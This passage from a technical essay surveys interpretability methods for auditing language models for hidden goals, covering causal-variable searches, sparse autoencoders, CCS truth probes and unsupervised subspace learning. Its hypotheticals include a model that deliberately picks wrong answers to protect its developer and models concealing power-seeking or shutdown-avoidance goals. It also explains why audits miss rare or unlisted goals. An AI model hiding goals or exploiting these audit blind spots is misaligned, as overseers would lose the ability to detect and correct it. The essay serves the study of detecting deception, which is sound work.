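Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by working out the position of the right option, but has also learned to choose a wrong option whenever the right one would embarrass its developer. A search for the position variable, tested on questions about coloured boxes, could reach an IIA of 100% without detecting the second variable, which is whether the right option would embarrass the developer. That variable has the same value in every base and source, so no swap changes it. Adding questions about the developer might not help, because the model would get some of them wrong and a filter like MIB's would exclude those pairs.

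The search has worked correctly here, but the causal model covers only one subspace and leaves the rest of the activations unassigned, so they can carry any information. Wu and colleagues say in their reply that a causal model with an IIA of 100% is faithful only for the interventions that the researchers performed.

An audit might test a model for a list of bad goals, such as gaining power, flattering users or avoiding shutdown, and find none of them. Each of these failed searches has the same possible explanations as the carry result. The larger problem is that the tests provide no evidence about goals that aren't on the list.

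Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden goal, a 50% chance that such a goal would be on the list, and a 90% chance that a test detects the goal it targets, with no false alarms. If every test comes back negative, the chance of a hidden goal falls from 20% to about 12%. Perfect tests would lower it only to 11%. With the original tests but a 90% chance that the goal is on the list, it would fall below 5%.

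Better coverage of possible hidden goals would help most, but nobody knows how complete the auditors' list is, and it can't be worked out from the test results. The developer has probably also trained the model against the goals that are easiest to name, so any goal that remains is less likely to be on the list. A negative audit is still good evidence against the listed goals if the tests are sensitive. Whether it is strong evidence against hidden goals in general depends on how the auditors chose the list.

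### Checks on a promising result

The easiest check is to test on held-out inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues deliberately used different names for training and testing, and found that their non-linear map failed on the unfamiliar names. A random split of the sentences would have put the same names in both sets and could have hidden the problem. But this check mainly detects memorization. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the false carry in Llama-3.1 also worked on held-out sums.

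A control hypothesis can reveal some errors that held-out inputs miss. The investigator runs the same search for a variable that the model almost certainly doesn't use. *Parasite Features* tests the hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether its verb is singular or plural, so that "the woman" would take "are". Pythia 1B handles ordinary English agreement well, so it is unlikely to use this rule. The freer map still had a strong effect in the predicted direction, and plain rotations had a weaker one. If a suspected goal scores no better than a nonsense hypothesis of the same form, the score is not evidence for the goal. The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same type of map, the same sites and the same amount of data.

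Running the search on a randomly initialized network shows how high a score the map can produce when the network has learned nothing. This check would have revealed the problem with the near-perfect results on Pythia, but it would probably miss the false carry, because an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that adds 10 to a sum. A variation is to randomize only the component that supposedly holds the variable, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP. The rest of the model keeps its training. If the swap still works, it probably doesn't rely on anything the component learned.

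Another useful test is to delete the subspace and compare the drop in task performance with the drop from deleting random subspaces of the same size. This gave some of the best evidence against the false carry, since deleting random planes left accuracy at 99.1% and deleting the supposed carry lowered it by only 0.3 points more. Deletion is harder to use on a hidden goal because it can change the model's behaviour only on prompts where the goal affects the output, and the investigator may not have found any.

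## Searching a sparse dictionary for a variable nobody has named

A list of suspected goals covers only what the auditors thought of. An SAE gives them thousands or even millions of features that don't depend on their guesses. They can look for features that correlate with a strange behaviour and read the texts on which those features are active. It is hard to choose among so many candidates and to notice when the right one is missing.

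### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc scores how well x matches one feature. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. The result, z, lists every feature's activation, nearly all of which are zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, so x̂ is a sum of at most K directions plus a constant. The b terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The dictionary can have far more directions than x has entries because each reconstruction uses only a few of them.

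An earlier version, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to small language models, has no TopK step. It keeps the activations sparse with a penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

The last term is a penalty equal to the sum of the activations times a constant α that the researcher chooses. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

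Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with an activation of 5 on the third alone. The activations sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the third direction, as would setting K to 1.

Neither loss depends on what the language model does with x. The SAE will probably merge the two axes into one feature if they nearly always occur together in these proportions, even if the model uses them as separate variables.

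### From a behaviour to a short list of features

Suppose a model refuses some harmless requests for no obvious reason. The investigator collects requests it refuses and similar ones it answers, runs the model on both, and records the SAE's feature activations. Recording them before the reply begins is best, because features in the reply may only reflect that the model is already refusing.

The investigator then ranks the features. The simplest ranking uses the difference in mean activation between the refused and the answered requests. Another option is to predict the outcome from all the features at once, using a regression known as Lasso. It chooses the weights β that minimize

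(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y contains the N outcomes and Z has one row of feature activations per request. A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero, so the investigator can adjust λ until, say, 20 features remain. Lasso tends not to select redundant features, which helps produce a varied list, but it may drop the feature the model uses and keep one correlated with it.

Both of these rankings are correlational. Attribution comes closer to measuring an effect, because it uses the model's own computation. For feature j, the score is

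aⱼ = (zⱼ − zⱼ′) × ∂m/∂zⱼ

The number m measures the behaviour, for example how much more likely the model is to begin with "I can't" than with "Sure". The activation zⱼ comes from the refused request and zⱼ′ from a matched request that the model answers. The score is a linear estimate of how much of m is due to the difference in that feature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making this estimate more reliable, and sets zⱼ′ to zero when no matched request exists. Because the score is still an estimate, the investigator has to change the feature and check how the behaviour responds.

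The next step is to describe the features that rank highest. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) show GPT-4o ten texts on which a feature is strongly active and ten on which it is only weakly active, and ask for a concept that separates them. They collect three candidate descriptions for each feature. A second model then marks which of 200 sampled texts fit each description, and they keep the description whose marks best match the feature's activations.

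They also prove a limit on how much a good description can lose. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature, or with and without the concept that describes it. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(concept) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(no concept), P(feature inactive))

For example, suppose a feature and its described concept each occur in 5% of requests, and the refusal rate is 30 points higher when the feature is active. If precision and recall are both 90%, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so the refusal rate must be at least 19 points higher for requests that fit the description than for requests that don't. If precision and recall are both 70%, the right-hand side is about 0.32, which exceeds the 30-point difference, so the description might not predict refusal at all.

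Finally, the investigator checks each description against requests that played no part in the search, and discards the ones that no longer predict refusal.

### How many features pass by chance

The check on fresh data is essential because the search covers so many features. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features that are irrelevant to refusal and ten that are relevant. The investigator accepts a feature if its p-value, the chance that an irrelevant feature would show an association at least this strong, is below 1%. About 655 irrelevant features will pass, so even if all ten relevant features pass too, they will make up only 1.5% of the list.

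The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false positive by the number of tests. For a 5% risk, the threshold becomes 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. This limits false positives but requires more data. With ten refused and ten answered requests, even a feature that is active on every refused request and none of the answered ones has a p-value of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ on a standard exact test, which is too high to pass. It would need at least 12 requests of each kind.

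The investigator can also choose a short list of features using one set of requests and test them on another. The correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only the features on the list, as long as the second set played no part in choosing them.

| Procedure | Threshold | Irrelevant features expected to pass | Requests of each kind a perfect feature needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 65,536 at 1% | 0.01 | about 655 | 5 |
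| Test all 65,536 with Bonferroni | 0.00000076 | at most 0.05 | 12 |
| Test a short list of 20 on fresh requests | 0.0025 | at most 0.05 | 6, plus those used to make the list |

Real features rarely separate refused requests from answered ones perfectly. If a feature is active on 20% of refused requests and 5% of answered ones, an investigator would need about 240 of each for it to reach the Bonferroni threshold on average. An investigator who has seen a behaviour only a dozen times will probably not find such a feature by statistics alone, and would do better to use attribution on individual prompts and then intervene on the features it identifies.

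Testing on fresh data removes chance associations, but not confounding. If all the refused requests are long, a feature that tracks length will pass every such test. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adjusts for confounders when selecting features. This works only for confounders the researcher has thought of, so the method still requires some prior knowledge.

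### The argument that dictionaries are for discovery

SAEs do badly at locating variables that someone has already specified, but Peng and colleagues argue that they can still be useful in searching for unspecified ones. For a known concept, an SAE's imperfect reconstruction is a handicap and prompting is a strong alternative. But when nobody can name the concept, an investigator needs a list to choose from, which methods that take a concept as input don't provide.

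Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery. A feature that misses half of the headlines expressing surprise is a poor detector, but a researcher can still get the idea of surprise from it, then label the headlines afresh and test the idea without the feature. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it explains how a representation that scores badly on known variables could still be useful.

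One of the paper's two main examples is a study by the same five authors, Movva and colleagues. The study covers three questions: which headlines people click on, which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to, and how many stars a restaurant review gives. The headline data came from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The researchers trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and used Lasso to select 20 features for each question.

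On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 resulting hypotheses were significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 20 in each set. Three other methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant ones. The gap was widest for headlines, where the SAE method had 15 significant hypotheses and the best alternative had five. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a direct question got fewer. All 15 headline hypotheses remained significant after the researchers controlled for hypotheses from an earlier study of the same data.

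These are real discoveries, but most of the individual effects are small. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing which of two headlines people clicked on more and 1 means always getting it right, the surprise hypothesis scores 0.56 by itself, and all 20 hypotheses together score 0.69.

Movva and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They labelled a Wikipedia article positive if it belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether the method could identify the topics from the labels. It identified two exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three guesses were too narrow or too broad. For example, it guessed New York state highways when the topic was roads across the north-eastern United States. A search for a hidden variable will probably give similar results, with descriptions that may suggest the right idea but still need correction.

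The other main example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a close relative of an SAE, whose 30 million features stand in for the neurons in the model's MLPs. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to improvise the line and pick a rhyme at the end. They traced the word "rabbit" back through the features that contributed to it, and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began.

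They then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, which led the model towards "habit", with different words leading up to the rhyme. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. These results are much stronger evidence about the model's computation than a correlation between features and poems would be.

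A second case from Lindsey and colleagues may be more relevant to finding unforeseen variables. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. One last-digit feature was active when the model had to add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model's output described carrying the one, which is not what the features showed. Someone searching only for a carry could easily have missed this mechanism. The case also suggests one reason why searches for a carry in other models failed, though those models may add differently.

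Peng and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a model away from a known behaviour. They reply that many important questions in auditing and the social sciences require finding a concept that is not known in advance. The second is that the division between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because SAEs may also prove useful for known ones. They accept this possibility and point to newer work in which SAEs steer better.

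### What the researchers already knew

In both main examples, the researchers started with a known behaviour as well as a set of activations, and only the variable behind the behaviour was unknown. Movva and colleagues had a label for every text, such as its click rate. Lindsey and colleagues had a prompt, a reply and a particular word to explain. They had also considered that the model might plan its rhymes, though they didn't expect it to.

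Someone investigating an odd refusal is in this position, but someone looking for a hidden goal that has never affected an output they have seen has nothing to rank the features by. Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs can discover unknown concepts, but their main examples support this only for cases where the investigator can already point to the behaviour.

Comparing two models can reveal a behaviour that nobody has named in advance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks features by how often they occur in one model's responses compared with another's. It found, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, presents information in tables more often than a Qwen3 model does. An auditor could use the same method to compare a suspicious model with an earlier version of itself. But the comparison can only reveal differences that appear in the responses,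 so it would miss a goal that doesn't affect the responses to the chosen prompts.

The headline study is also limited as evidence about causal variables because its SAE features came from an embedding model that represents the headlines, while the clicks came from people. It shows that features can suggest good hypotheses about text, but it doesn't localize anything that caused the clicks. To find a causal variable in a language model, an investigator needs features from that model's own activations and an intervention like the ones on the poems.

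It is also unclear how much the rhyme and addition results depend on the dictionary. Arora and colleagues applied improved attribution to ordinary MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, which made neurons about as efficient as SAE features. They also repeated another of the Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies, in which the model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and used them to steer the answer. An investigator tracing a behaviour might therefore not need an SAE, and should at least run the same search on neurons for comparison.

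Once researchers had the idea of rhyme planning, they could test it without a dictionary. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses steering to change rhymes in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes on three model families and could read the future rhyme at the line break in all three. But swapping activations showed that only Gemma-3 27B relied on this information. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since an added direction can control a rhyme even in a model that doesn't normally plan that way. The results do suggest that the discovery in Claude 3.5 Haiku won't hold for every model.

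### When the variable isn't in the dictionary

A search can only return features the dictionary contains. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the model hadn't planned or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word, and they couldn't tell which. They estimate their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are a selection of its successes.

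A sparse dictionary is most likely to miss rare variables. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if a model's representations are sums of a few basic features from a fixed set, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features. A larger dictionary keeps those and adds less common ones. Their experiments on two embedding models fit this prediction. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 features also appeared in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features.

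This makes a hidden goal hard to find, because a goal active in one text in a million would be among the last things a general dictionary learned. According to the same theory, training the dictionary on texts where the goal is often active should help. But to collect such texts, the investigator needs some idea of what triggers the goal.

An SAE may split even a common variable among several features. Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs had at least three features for apostrophes, covering contexts such as "don't" and "we'll" separately. This splitting can greatly increase the data a statistical search needs. Suppose a variable is present in every refused request and absent from every answered one, but the SAE has divided it among 50 features, each active on 2% of the refused requests. The search would need 12 requests of each kind for a single feature to pass the Bonferroni threshold, but more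 than 1,000 of each kind for each of the 50 to pass.

A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) repeats an example from earlier work. A dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", so the general feature may stay inactive on "lion". An investigator who tested the general feature would find exceptions with no apparent pattern, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the variable.

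Larger dictionaries may reduce the problem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, and found that the two largest dictionaries recovered every level best. In some cases, a broad feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. More training data is less reliable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that absorption did not steadily decrease as they trained SAEs on more activations.

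### Different training runs find different features

The features in a dictionary also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initialization. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two SAEs were closely aligned. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller model, 42% were shared, and after nine runs about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

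Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest counterpart in another run responded to something unrelated. An investigator who trains a single SAE will probably miss some interpretable features by chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to worry less about this. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features were also more often about trivial patterns such as word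 fragments.

Together, these features spanned a similar subspace across runs, although the individual directions within it changed. For localization, this suggests treating a group of related features as the candidate and testing the subspace they span. Few searches currently do this, because a subspace is harder to describe than a single feature.

An investigator who takes an SAE from a public collection can't infer from its reconstruction score that another run would have found the same features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on limited data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2 2B. For one type of SAE, those trained on 25 or 50 million activations reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. But only 29% of features closely matched the reference when the SAE was trained on 50 million activations, and only 2% when it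 was trained on 5 million.

Training several SAEs shows which features are stable, meaning that they keep appearing. In a search for a hidden goal, it would be better to test the stable features first and keep the others for later than to discard the others. Gerasimov and colleagues show that a dictionary built from stable features can reconstruct activations about as well as an ordinary one. But their unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so a filter for stability will tend to remove rare features, and a hidden goal may well be rare.

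### Misleading descriptions and missing words

Automatic descriptions of features can be wrong, and a researcher who sees only the description may not notice. Cunningham and colleagues scored their descriptions by asking a language model to predict a feature's activity from its description, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored −0.11, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds as reasonable as the rest. Descriptions have probably improved since 2023, but Gerasimov and colleagues cite later work in which features from randomly initialized networks also received plausible descriptions.

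An accurate description can also leave out what matters. The "green" feature in the poem experiments is active on the word "green" in many contexts, so an automatic description would probably cover only that and omit that the model uses the feature at a line break to plan a rhyme. To learn this, the researchers had to look at where the feature was active and what happened when they changed it. Likewise, a feature described as "mentions of the developer" might have an innocent role in most texts and control a hidden goal in a few.

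Some variables may have no ordinary name, a problem reflected in the title of *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). The addition feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 shows how this can happen. Besides sums, the feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements, company accounts and journal citations. In one citation, the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ended in 9. The year of publication was the sum of the two, so it had to end in 5. A person or a language model reading these texts would struggle to see what they shared. Lindsey and colleagues could identify the feature because they had also plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

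For a feature like this, the description step fails, and so does the later check on fresh data, because another model can't label texts for a concept that nobody has put into words. The investigator can still keep the feature as a set of numbers and test whether changing it changes the behaviour. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature in the journal citation with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

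## Learning subspaces or a causal model without labels

Because an SAE can split one variable among dozens of features, some unsupervised methods look for larger units. They divide activations into subspaces that might each hold one variable, or they learn a high-level causal model. Without labels, these methods need another way to distinguish a real variable from an arbitrary mixture of several.

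### Why an assumption has to replace the labels

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone can't do this. Suppose there are two or more independent variables z₁, …, z_d, so that their joint density is the product p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible values onto itself, with both of these properties:

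∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

The condition on the derivatives means each new variable depends on all of the old ones, and the condition on the probabilities means the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones. Any data that z could have generated could therefore have come from the mixture f(z) instead.

For example, let z₁ be how dangerous a request is and z₂ how long it is, and suppose both are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

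w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normal variables. But each mixes z₁ and z₂, so making a request more dangerous by 1 raises w₁ by 0.71 and lowers w₂ by 0.71. A plot of the activations shows a round cloud, which gives an investigator no reason to prefer one pair of axes to the other.

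The theorem also applies to variables that are not normal, even though only normal variables give a round cloud. Two uniform variables fill a square, so a rotation would be easy to spot. However, we can convert each uniform variable into a normal one, rotate the pair, and convert back. The result fills the original square evenly but mixes the two variables.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that infinite data would not help, but that real data may have structure that favours the right variables. A method can exploit such structure by making assumptions about it. For example, if the variables are independent and not normal, and the data are a linear mixture of them, a classical method can recover them up to their order and scale. An SAE relies on the assumption of sparsity instead.

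The theorem also covers only passive observation, but an investigator can change a network's activations. If refusal depends only on z₁, changing z₂ does not affect it, but changing either w₁ or w₂ does. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites work in which data from interventions make hidden variables identifiable, meaning that only one solution fits the data.

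Choosing among solutions is hard in practice as well. Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models on images, using six methods and seven datasets whose true variables they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well a model separated these variables. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Scores computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. An investigator might therefore train several models, one of which isolates a hidden variable, and be unable to tell which one.

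### Logical consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to use logic instead of labels to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few features other than truth should behave this way.

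Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, which removes most of the effect of the words themselves. A probe p then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

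L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text. The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other part is the confidence term, which discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one option) and 83.7% for a supervised probe. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). A tool for detecting deception would need to be similarly independent of the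 model's output.

The method still needs some human input. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle. Someone must also build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, and so must choose in advance which contrast to look for.

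*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) also proves that logical consistency is a very weak requirement. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. Tracking whether the question mentions an animal therefore gives as low a loss as tracking whether the answer is true.

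This result, like the theorem on flexible maps by Sutter and colleagues, proves that a misleading solution exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at predicting whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many instead identified the added word every time. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

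In a subtler test, Alice answered the example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, and gave no opinion on the final question. When the final question was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent. They expect stricter logical tests to fail too, because representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict human text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. This is a serious problem for an auditor because a deceptive model probably represents what the user believes, and a probe could find that instead of what the model represents as true.

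Later work partly supports this explanation. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2 7B with one of the two loss terms at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot, so CCS worked on these datasets mostly because the direction it found was prominent.

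But these probes read the activations at the answer word. At the full stop after it, using the most prominent difference between the paired texts gave accuracies of only 51% to 56% on three datasets, while CCS reached 92% to 98%. So consistency does help in some cases.

Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with an eigenproblem, which can be solved exactly and so doesn't depend on a random starting point. The solutions are directions along which the sum of each pair's activations varies little compared with the activations themselves. Accuracy is similar to that of CCS, and the eigenvalues show whether a dataset contains one clear contrast or several. An investigator could use them to tell that the result is ambiguous, but not to tell which contrast corresponds to truth.

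*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another fix, which is to group similar pairs and normalize each group separately to remove distracting features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this in preliminary experiments for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and didn't think it changed their discouraging conclusions. When they used several methods to judge the accuracy of political statements with Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

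Canavan and colleagues also tested whether methods could detect malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. No method trained on this data scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labels for an easy, unrelated task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of the model. An investigator looking for a hidden goal would have similarly unbalanced data and, as Canavan and colleagues warn, no labels for checking whether the method had failed.

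A goal is not itself true or false, so CCS could at most provide a lie detector for questions about goals. The auditor could ask whether the model has an undisclosed aim and read the answer from the probe. A model that represents truth at all probably does so fairly consistently, as CCS assumes, but too many other features are also consistent, including the answer that the model's assistant character would give.

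### Separate subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, assume that a model represents different variables in orthogonal subspaces. They observe that a variable has only one value at a time. The subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob, so a model can pack the directions for all possible names into a small subspace with little interference. But the subject and the topic occur together, so packing them into the same subspace would cause interference.

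Their method, neighbour distance minimization (NDM), learns a rotation R of the whole activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into subspaces. It minimizes

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ (distance from ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ to its nearest neighbour)

Here ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the nth rotated activation vector that lies in subspace s, and the neighbours are the corresponding parts of the other N − 1 vectors.

To see why this helps, suppose two variables each take ten values, a model stores them on the two axes of a plane, and the data contain each of the 100 combinations once. Along either correct axis, the points have only ten distinct positions, so every point has a neighbour at distance zero. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the points have 100 distinct positions along each axis, so every distance is above zero. This would not work for the normally distributed variables in the earlier example, because every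 rotation should score about the same.

Gradient descent can't optimize the number of subspaces, so NDM starts with many small ones. During training, it estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another, and merges pairs whose mutual information is too high. In a toy network that packed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

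Huang and Hahn then ran five tests on GPT-2 Small, using circuits that earlier researchers had identified. Four use sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The fifth uses sentences that the model should complete with a later year than the one given. In each test, they swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unequally the effects were spread across subspaces. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of the effect. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

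| Information swapped | NDM | Clustered SAE features | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Position of the subject, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Position of the subject, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Name of the subject, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Last two digits of the starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

On these raw figures, NDM averages 0.69 and clustered SAE features 0.68. Huang and Hahn report a larger advantage, 0.71 against 0.56, because their average includes versions of each score that adjust for the size and variance of the subspaces. The adjustment is reasonable, since swapping a larger subspace usually has a larger effect. But the NDM results come from the settings that did best on these same tests, so the choice of partition relied partly on knowledge of the circuits. The tests also measure only how concentrated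 an effect is, whereas IIA measures whether the output matches a causal model's prediction.

The subspaces are often easy to interpret. To interpret one, Huang and Hahn collect other texts whose activations point in a similar direction within it. For one occurrence of the word "a" in GPT-2, four separate subspaces encoded the current word, the previous word ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licences and permission). Each of the four kept the same role in the other texts they examined, but some other subspaces change role or have no clear meaning.

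Huang and Hahn also tried NDM on larger models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B. One prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics", and on prompts of this kind it copied about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then swapped in activations from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model has no fact to recall. Making this swap in one subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, made the model copy every time. Another swap, designed to disrupt only copying, had no effect in that subspace but did have an effect in a different, 64-dimensional one. NDM had separated recall from copying without labels, though Huang and Hahn needed a hypothesis about the two mechanisms to write the test prompts.

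It is less clear whether variables are generally orthogonal. Miller and colleagues found that the features of an SAE for Gemma-2 2B don't become nearly orthogonal unless training penalizes overlap. This is consistent with NDM, which allows overlap within a subspace, but orthogonality between variables needs its own evidence. When Miller and colleagues added the penalty and adapted the model to it, they could change one feature with less effect on others. For example, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" in a maths problem with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

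NDM's main attraction for finding a hidden goal is that it gives an investigator few candidates to test. Huang and Hahn start from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B can have at most 48 of them, whereas a typical dictionary has tens of thousands of features. An investigator could swap each subspace and see which ones affect a suspicious behaviour.

However, a goal that is either active or inactive might need only one or two dimensions, and would then share its subspace with other information. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that NDM may miss small variables for this reason. A rarely active goal would also have little influence on an average over all activations. If it were active only in conversations about the developer, for example, it would share information with the subspace for that topic, and NDM might merge the two. NDM's assumption seems plausible for variables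 that a model uses in most texts, such as position and topic, but much less plausible for a rare goal.

### A few causal factors

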